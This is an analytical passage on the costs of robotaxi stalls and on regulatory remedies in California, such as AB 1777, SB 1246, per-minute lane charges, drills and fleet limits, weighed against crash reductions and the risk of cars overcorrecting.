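Blocked ambulances account for about 1% of the total harm in the low case, 8% in the middle case and 74% in the high case. In the middle case, a blocked ambulance does about 90 times as much harm as the ordinary delay, so ambulances would account for most of the total only if more than about one stall in 90 blocked one. That rate is plausible outside a fire station or a hospital, but much less so on an ordinary street.

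These totals leave out delays to fire engines and police cars, and crashes caused by the stall. At the invented rate used earlier, one crash in 20,000 stops, crashes that each did $1 million of harm would add $50 per stop. The result depends most on how often stalls block ambulances and how urgent those calls are, and better records could establish both.

### Comparing stalls with the crashes a fleet avoids

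Waymo's figures imply that its cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would, and the rates from IIHS imply 1.2 fewer. If we assume that an injury crash does $100,000 to $300,000 of harm, the fleet avoids $120,000 to $930,000 of crash harm per million miles.

If each stall does $336 of harm, as in the middle case, stalls would cancel that benefit at a rate of one every 360 to 2,800 miles. If each does $3,800 of harm, as in the high case, one every 4,100 to 32,000 miles would be enough. SFCTA's strictest limit, one stop every 8,000 miles, falls inside the second range. A fleet at that limit therefore almost certainly does more good than harm in the middle case, but it might not in the high case. Completing the calculation would require Waymo's stall rate on ordinary days, which Waymo has not published.

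The balance may also vary by city. IIHS found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco, where its stalls have caused the most trouble.

A large net benefit would not justify the stalls, because most of the crash reduction comes from better driving and would remain if the cars stalled less. The stopping threshold should depend on how much crash risk each stop avoids. A stall that costs $336 is worthwhile if its chance of preventing an injury crash is at least one in 300 to one in 900, depending on how much harm the crash would do. If the crash would kill someone, a chance of one in 28,000 is enough. A car should therefore stop far more readily for a worker on foot than for a traffic cone.

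### How companies could game the measure

Once permits depend on any of these counts, companies could find ways to lower it without reducing the harm much, which is an example of the Goodhart effect. The simplest way is to end stalls just below the threshold. Suppose a fleet has 60 stalls of 130 seconds and 40 of ten minutes. If the company shortens the 60 to 115 seconds, its count of stops over two minutes falls by 60%. But the total time its cars are stalled falls by only 3%, and the delay to other drivers by about 1%, if traffic is the same in each case.

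A car could also creep forward a few metres every 100 seconds, turning one long stall into several short ones that nobody has to report. A regulator can look for a suspicious number of stops just under two minutes and count stops that happen close together as one. Measuring the delay would remove most of the incentive to keep stops under two minutes, because a stall of 115 seconds does nearly as much harm as one of 125.

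If the count depends on what kind of help ended a stall, a company can change the count by relabeling the help. It could call remote driving "guidance", for instance, or describe an agent's answer as a routine confirmation that the car did not need. A count based on how long the car blocked the lane avoids this problem.

Hurried recovery is more dangerous. A company under pressure to clear stalled cars might tell remote agents to approve paths without looking properly, or have a car pull over before anyone has checked underneath it. The stall count would fall, making this overcorrection look like progress. Regulators could check for it by publishing the stall rate together with crashes that happen within a few minutes of a restart.

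Companies could also withdraw from difficult streets. That would be sensible during a flood, but a company that stopped serving the Tenderloin to improve its figures would leave people there without its service. Rates for each district would reveal such a withdrawal. If justified stops, such as those for a failed sensor, were exempt, companies could also hide bad stops by classifying them as justified. Auditors could check for this by reviewing the vehicle logs for a random sample of stops.

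### One combined figure or several

Adding the dollar cost of stalls to that of crashes would give a single figure for comparing fleets. The main objection is that smoother traffic could then offset injuries. At $336 a stall and $9.4 million a death, a fleet that prevented 28,000 stalls but killed one more person would keep the same score. A fleet at SFCTA's strictest limit has that many stalls in about 224 million miles.

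In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that better weights would not solve this problem, because any weighted total lets one group's safety outweigh another's. He asks how many fire trucks a robotaxi could block if a rich passenger in a hurry was willing to pay for it. He proposes instead a set of minimum requirements, all of which a fleet has to meet. For example, it should crash no more often than comparable human drivers and should not shift risk onto pedestrians or other identifiable groups. He thinks companies need to avoid patterns such as stopping in a lane and blocking emergency vehicles, even if their overall crash record is good.

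Koopman and Widen would write this approach into the definition of safety. ISO 26262, a widely used car safety standard, counts only physical injury as harm. Koopman and Widen would also count "negative societal externalities" as losses, and would call a system acceptably safe only if it meets every constraint. One of their sample constraints is that a car should leave the travel lane when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software estimates. Another is that it should avoid a street where a robotaxi has already got stuck.

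The reply is that limits also involve trade-offs, only less openly. If a regulator allows 200 obstructions of first responders per 100 million miles instead of 100, it has decided that the stricter limit is not worth the delayed service or extra crashes it would cause. A reader responding to Koopman's essay made a similar point about the value of mobility. Strictly enforcing a 40-mile-per-hour limit on interstate highways would reduce crashes, but the reader doubted that society would or should accept it. Limits also give a company little reason to improve once it has met them, although Koopman thinks it reasonable to stop there.

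The objection is strong enough to rule out a single score for granting permits. Regulators should publish injury crashes, hours of delay and obstructed emergency responses separately, with a limit on each, so that a company cannot use a good result on one to offset a bad result on another. Elayan and Kontar similarly score safety, efficiency and interaction separately. Their efficiency score would not capture a long stall, however, because it depends on following distance and on how the car behind responds to changes in speed.

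Prices are still useful for decisions within those limits. An operator choosing between one more retrieval crew and a longer average wait needs a price for each extra minute people spend in the queue. An engineer setting a stopping threshold has to compare delay with crash risk somehow, and a stated price lets other people check the comparison.

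## Choosing rules that make operators pay for stalls

A stall can result from how readily the car stops, how much the operator spends on recovery, or when and where it sends its cars. Each rule below puts pressure on only some of these decisions.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly affects | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-second answer to first responders | In force since July 2026 | Recovery | Call logs |
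| Emergency geofencing messages | In force since July 2026 | Deployment | Time and area of each message, positions of cars |
| Notices of noncompliance | In force since July 2026 | All three, weakly | A police officer who sees the violation |
| Permit restrictions | In use | Deployment | Evidence of danger |
| Technicians on request, with penalties | Signed, starts July 2028 | Recovery | Times of request and arrival |
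| Charge per minute of blocked lane | No known bill | Threshold and recovery | Length and place of each stall, traffic |
| Cost recovery for police and fire crews | City fee in drafting in July 2026 | Recovery | Crew time |
| Fleet limits tied to stalls | Proposed | Deployment and recovery | Stall rates or drill results |
| Emergency plans and drills | Proposed | Recovery and deployment | Records of past mass stalls |
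| Liability to people harmed | No known bill | Threshold and recovery | Proof of delay and its effects |
| Protection for reasonable decisions to proceed | No known bill | Threshold | Vehicle logs |

### What California has required since July 2026

Three of these duties come from AB 1777, a 2024 state law. FindLaw reproduces the law's section on emergencies. An operator of driverless cars must staff a phone line for emergency officials and answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice link that reaches a person within 30 seconds.

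During the power cut, one San Francisco dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo, mostly on hold, so a quick answer would be an improvement. But the section sets no deadline for moving the car. The person who answers must be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Read literally, the "or" lets a company comply even if that person can only immobilize the car, which is useless if the car is already stuck.

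An emergency geofencing message directs a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to pass that direction on to its fleet. The rule sets no deadline for the cars to leave, although the California DMV says that any car inside must leave and that a company whose cars stay may face restrictions or suspension. These messages work best on cars that can still drive. A car waiting in a junction for a remote agent may still be unable to leave after the message is sent.

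The strongest incentive in the section is that the DMV cannot renew a company's permit, or allow its cars to drive in a wider range of conditions, unless the company certifies that it fully complies with the duties on telephone lines, voice links and manual overrides. Because the company certifies its own compliance, this incentive depends on someone checking call logs.

The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or stop it from driving in certain weather. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV used its permit powers in November to bar Waymo from freeways over "recurring incursions" into construction zones. That ban was a response to cars that moved when they shouldn't have, and there has been no known similar restriction over stalls since July.

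The legal test may explain part of this. According to the law firm Covington, the DMV can revoke a permit over an imminent hazard, or if it judges that there is an unreasonable risk of accidents, deaths, injuries or "exacerbating injury". Blocking an ambulance could count as "exacerbating injury", but delaying a thousand people by an hour each would not clearly meet any of these criteria.

### Whether a stall can lead to a notice

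A stall can lead to a notice of noncompliance if it breaks traffic law, as needlessly blocking traffic does. Under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a peace officer may issue the notice after seeing an alleged violation of the Vehicle Code, or of a local traffic ordinance adopted under it, while the autonomous technology is engaged.

Such notices are less likely for stalled cars because the DMV describes the process as one for "moving violations", and an officer may not think that includes a stationary car. The company can also argue that its car stopped for safety, which an officer at the roadside cannot easily disprove. If the car's system has shut down, the process may not apply at all, because the technology is no longer engaged.

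The company must send each notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice carries no automatic fine and creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. Philip Koopman told Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, that even a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, and that what matters is how officials use the information. The law's author, Assemblymember Phil Ting, also intended officials to use it. The Assembly Democratic Caucus (2024) explained that with enough data the DMV could track safety better and adjust permits. Critics cited by Land Line said the law does not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to report one.

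There is no known count of the notices issued since July, for stalls or anything else, so nobody outside the DMV and the companies can tell whether police use the power.

San Francisco already fines Waymo for illegal parking. These tickets go to a vehicle's owner, so they don't require a driver. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports 8,309 of them from January 2025 to mid-July 2026, with fines of $957,008, or about $115 each. Waymo received almost as many in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, but its fleet grew over that time, so this is only weak evidence that the fines failed to change its behaviour. Nothing suggests that many of the tickets were for stalls.

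### The penalties that start in 2028

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires a company to send a technician immediately when one of its cars becomes immobilized or obstructs traffic, or when an emergency official asks for one. If a shared failure threatens to immobilize a substantial number of its cars, the company must immediately tell local authorities where those cars are. It must also have enough remote staff to respond immediately to all requests, unless the mobile network has failed.

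City attorneys and county counsel can sue for up to $5,000 for each failure to send a technician or give notice. They can seek up to $10,000 for each car that interferes with an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. The money goes to the city or county, and the court must consider how long the obstruction lasted, what harm it did and whether it was a repeat.

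The 30-minute clock can miss serious delays because it starts only when dispatchers ask the company to move the car. In the power cut, the ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and dispatchers first asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28, so the $10,000 penalty would not have applied until 5:58. The ambulance might have got past the car before then, even though SFMTA reported that it arrived 40 minutes late. The clock also does not start while a dispatcher is on hold, so the penalty depends on companies obeying the 30-second rule. The obstruction in Austin lasted about a minute and would not have triggered the penalty.

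The duty to send a technician goes too far in the other direction. On its face, it covers any incident in which a car obstructs traffic, even if the car would drive on before the technician arrived. In over 96% of Waymo's long stops during the power cut, the car did drive on before a technician arrived. Courts can take this into account when they set a penalty, and the DMV has until July 2028 to write guidelines on response times.

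The Senate Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes a stricter March version of the bill, which gave companies five minutes to clear a blocked lane if the car could drive and 30 if it needed a crew or a tow. It also required one remote worker for every three robotaxis, so a fleet of 3,000 would have needed 1,000 on duty, compared with about 70 at Waymo. The committee found no agreement on the right ratio. Studies had suggested ratios from one worker for two cars to one for 12, and a recent experiment supported one for five to seven. But the people in that experiment monitored simulated cars, whereas Waymo's agents only answer requests. The final version requires a company to be able to respond to every request, which is a better rule because the company can comply by hiring staff or by building cars that need less help.

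The union SEIU California sponsored the bill. Its supporters include highway patrol officers, police chiefs and firefighters, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office. The office cites a car that got stranded near a grass fire in August 2025, which a patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to move. Conklin (2026) argued for the League of California Cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that taxpayers should not pay to move stalled cars.

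The industry's trade association, the state chamber of commerce and several truck developers opposed the March version. The Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that many of the bill's provisions were rigid mandates where a performance standard would be enough. The criticism still applies to one clause of the final law, which lets a contractor supply technicians only if it employs at least 50 of them or uses tow operators with public contracts. In *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance called an earlier form of this clause "seemingly arbitrary", because a small towing firm nearby might clear the road sooner.

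The same committee pointed out that city attorneys can already prosecute passenger carriers that break the law. None of the best-known stalls is known to have led to such a case, so the size of the new penalties may matter less than having a law that defines exactly what city attorneys can sue over. The law also requires the DMV to publish quarterly statistics for each company, drawn from records that include immobilizations, obstructions and technicians' response times. If the DMV includes all of these, outsiders will finally be able to compare companies' stalls.

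### How large a charge would have to be

A charge for blocking a lane could correct the stopping threshold directly. In the earlier example, a 15-minute stall cost other people $100, of which the developer bore $10, and each crash cost the developer $1 million in all. A charge of F per stall changes its threshold to

(bD + F) / (aH + R).

| Charge per minute | Charge per 15-minute stall | Developer's threshold | Ratio to society's |
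|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| $1 | $15 | 1 in 40,000 | 0.25 |
| $6 | $90 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| $20 | $300 | 1 in 3,200 | 3.1 |

The right charge here is $90, less than one of San Francisco's parking tickets. A small charge on every stall applies to every decision the software makes, whereas a big company can ignore an occasional ticket, as Koopman rightly says. Covering every stall matters more than the size of the charge. The city recorded about one incident for every 38 of Waymo's long stops in the power cut. If it charged only for the stalls it recorded, at that rate it would need to charge $3,420 for each one to match that $90.

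The charge would also have to be larger if R, the extra penalty for a crash, were larger. With R at $5 million instead of $500,000, a charge of $540 per stall would be needed to raise the threshold to society's. The company would then spend up to $550 to avoid a stall that does $100 of harm. Correcting an excessive penalty for crashes would be cheaper than offsetting it with an excessive charge for stalls.

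A flat rate per minute has another fault, because delay rises with the square of the stall's length. On the one-lane street in the earlier pricing example, with delay valued at $29.15 per vehicle-hour, a rate that is right for a ten-minute stall charges too much for shorter stalls and too little for longer ones.

| Length of stall | Harm to drivers | Flat charge of $18.20 a minute |
|---|---|---|
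| 2 minutes | $7 | $36 |
| 10 minutes | $182 | $182 |
| 30 minutes | $1,640 | $546 |

The last row overstates the harm if drivers can turn round, but the pattern is clear enough. A flat charge is too high for a short, useful wait for a remote agent and too low for a car left in the road. A better charge would start near zero and rise with each minute the car is stopped.

Companies already report the time and place of their long stops to the California Public Utilities Commission, so the state could calculate such a charge without new sensors. The reports would also have to include stops that end without help and stops outside passenger service. Companies would dispute the traffic estimates, but a published table of rates by street and hour would settle most disputes.

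### Recovering costs, limiting fleets and requiring drills

Cost recovery is simpler, because a city only has to record how long its crews spent on a stalled car. San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan has proposed a related fee. Charges like these would do little about stalls that no crew attends, and a low fee could encourage companies to leave the work to the city. Suppose four firefighters spend 15 minutes moving a car and the city bills $100 for their wages, while the company's own crew would cost $150. The company would save $50 by relying on the fire department. The fee should therefore exceed what the company would pay to do the job itself, and include something for the calls that the firefighters could not answer meanwhile.

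Drills test whether a company can cope with a mass stall before one happens. SFMTA asked regulators to require emergency plans suited to the size of each fleet, exercises with city agencies, and an update whenever a fleet or its area expands. It had found companies most cooperative when a permit decision was pending, so regulators have good reason to make a successful drill a condition of expansion. A written plan alone is little proof that a company is ready, since Waymo's emergency hotline failed in both June and December 2025.

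A drill could also set the limit on how many cars a company may run. In the power cut, people had to retrieve at least 63 of the 829 Waymos in the area, or about one in 13. Suppose a company shows that its crews can retrieve 40 cars an hour. If the city wants the streets clear within an hour of a similar failure, the company could run about 530 cars there at that rate. To run more, it could hire more crews or show that a smaller share of its cars would need retrieving.

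Growth limits based on everyday stall rates, as in the framework from San Francisco's transport planners, put pressure on a company's whole operation because growth is worth so much to it. But a company far below the limit has little reason to improve, while one close to it has a very strong reason to hide stalls or rush cars out of them. A limit based on retrieval capacity is harder to game because the city can watch a retrieval drill.

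### Paying people who are harmed, and protecting reasonable driving

Under SB 1246, the city collects the penalties, and delayed patients and drivers get nothing. A legislature could give them a right to compensation, which tort law now mostly denies. For ordinary delays, the sums are too small to be worth distributing, so a charge paid to the government makes more sense.

It is hard to hold operators liable for blocking ambulances because families must prove that the delay caused a particular death. In the earlier example, a delay raised deaths among 100 patients from 40 to 50, but no family could show that the delay had probably killed their relative. A statute could award each of the 50 families a fifth of its loss, so that the company would pay for ten deaths in total, the number it caused. This would require good estimates of how delay affects survival, and hospitals might have to release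 records that families would rather keep private.

Protecting reasonable decisions to proceed changes the other side of the ratio by reducing the developer's loss from a crash. A crash would not count against the company's permit if a careful human driver would also have driven on. In the example, removing this extra penalty doubles the developer's threshold, though it is still only a fifth of society's. A charge of $40 per stall would then raise it to society's level, compared with $90 before.

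Companies could call every bad decision reasonable, so they should have to produce the vehicle's logs and show the risk that the system had estimated before the crash. The injured person should still receive compensation, since the protection is meant to remove only the extra penalty. Neither AB 1777 nor SB 1246 offers this protection.

### Whether cities, states or Congress should decide

San Diego's council voted unanimously in September to ask the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). Transport officials there repeated the demand after the freeway bar and the incident on the trolley tracks (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026). A 2024 state bill to require local approval for robotaxi services died in committee. City officials know which streets their fire engines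 use, but a car that crosses five city boundaries in an hour could face five schedules of charges. A state schedule with local rates would avoid most of that.

Congress could overrule state and local governments. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would pre-empt their laws on driverless cars, according to the Senate Committee on Transportation. In April the committee thought the bill's chances were unclear but expected similar proposals to keep coming. Two other federal proposals, Congressman Kevin Mullin's bill on emergency crews and the AV Safety Data Act, would increase pressure on operators over stalls. If Congress pre-empts state rules without passing something like these, operators could escape the few penalties they now face for stalls.

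### When cars become too willing to move

The $20 charge in the earlier table is an overcorrection, because the developer's cars would drive on at three times the risk that society should accept. On a quiet street where a stall does only $10 of harm, the $90 charge that was right on the busier street would make the cars accept about nine times the risk they should. Any flat charge will be too high somewhere, and the people harmed there will be the ones the cars hit.

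Waymo's recent history gives regulators reason to watch for this, but doesn't show that it has happened. The company made its cars more assertive in 2025 and, after the power cut, reduced their checks at dark signals. It faced no charge for stalls when it made the first change, which suggests that commercial pressure alone can raise the threshold for stopping.

Waymo's cars also passed stopped school buses illegally in the autumn of 2025. NHTSA opened an inquiry that October, after a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove round it while the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. Austin's school district counted about 20 illegal passes by early December, several of them after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. Waymo recalled just over 3,000 cars that month to correct the fault.

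No public evidence links these violations to the more assertive driving. The timing is consistent with a link, and so is the pattern in Atlanta, where the car stopped and then went on. But software that misread the bus's signals could produce the same pattern without any change in the threshold. In one case a remote agent had given the car wrong information, which suggests another cause.

Waymo could settle the question by replaying recorded encounters with school buses on the software from before and after it made the cars more assertive. If the newer version passed more buses given the same sensor data, the change contributed. Regulators could do a rougher check by comparing illegal passes per encounter before and after each major update.

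Notices of noncompliance would be a useful record because they can cover both a car that blocks a junction and one that illegally passes a school bus. If notices for stalls fall while those for illegal passes and driving into closures rise, the DMV should suspect overcorrection. It could then lower the charge or restrict the update without waiting for an injury.

### Charging for the blocked lane and not for the stop

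A rule that simply rewards movement can make a car choose badly even when a good place to stop is nearby. Suppose a robotaxi reaches a flooded street. It can stop in its lane, pull over to the kerb with a 1 in 50,000 chance of a crash, or drive through with a 1 in 5,000 chance. With the same costs as before, pulling over is best for society.

| Rule | Developer's cost: stop in lane | Developer's cost: pull over | Developer's cost: drive through | What the car does |
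|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | $10 | $20 | $200 | Stops in lane |
| $90 for a blocked lane | $100 | $20 | $200 | Pulls over |
| $90 for any stop | $100 | $110 | $200 | Stops in lane |
| $300 for any stop | $310 | $320 | $200 | Drives through the flood |

A charge for any stop gives developers no reason to make a car pull over to the kerb instead of stopping in the lane. If the charge is too small, the car still blocks the lane, and if it is large enough to prevent the stop, the car takes a risk that nobody wants. A charge that applies only while a car blocks a lane gives developers a reason to build cars that can find a kerb, a side street or a driveway.

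The rates should be higher in front of a fire station or on railway tracks, where there is more reason for a stalled car to move a short distance. There should be no charge after a car touches a person until someone has checked that the car can move safely. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian because it moved to clear the lane, and the charges should not encourage another company to have its cars move in that situation.

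Operators can still object that a stop is the safe fallback and that penalizing it punishes good engineering. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox made a related point to the California commission about reporting minimal risk conditions. The objection is strong against heavy fines. In the example, a $10,000 fine for every stall would make a developer accept a 1 in 100 chance of a crash to avoid a stall.

The objection is much weaker against a charge that matches the harm. If a sensor fails and driving on would carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, the developer expects to lose $1,000 by continuing and $100 by stopping, including the charge, so the car still stops. The company pays for the lane it used without anyone having to call the stop a fault, just as a builder pays to close a pavement.

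SB 1246's $10,000 penalty is also less dangerous than its size suggests. Suppose that one stall in 1,000 blocks an emergency crew, that one in ten of those lasts long enough to qualify, and that courts always impose the maximum. The penalty would average $1 per stall, which barely changes the threshold. But once an official has asked for a technician, the company can lose the whole $10,000 by being slow. The penalty therefore mainly encourages faster recovery, which is the response least likely to make a car drive into someone.

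Permit decisions differ from charges because losing a permit can cost an operator far more than the harm from any one stall. When deciding on permits, regulators should therefore separate stops that any sound system would have made from stops caused by the system's own failings, a distinction Bryant Walker Smith drew in 2022. A stopped car should count towards a fleet limit if it was in working order and a competent human would have driven along the road, but not if it had a broken driveshaft.
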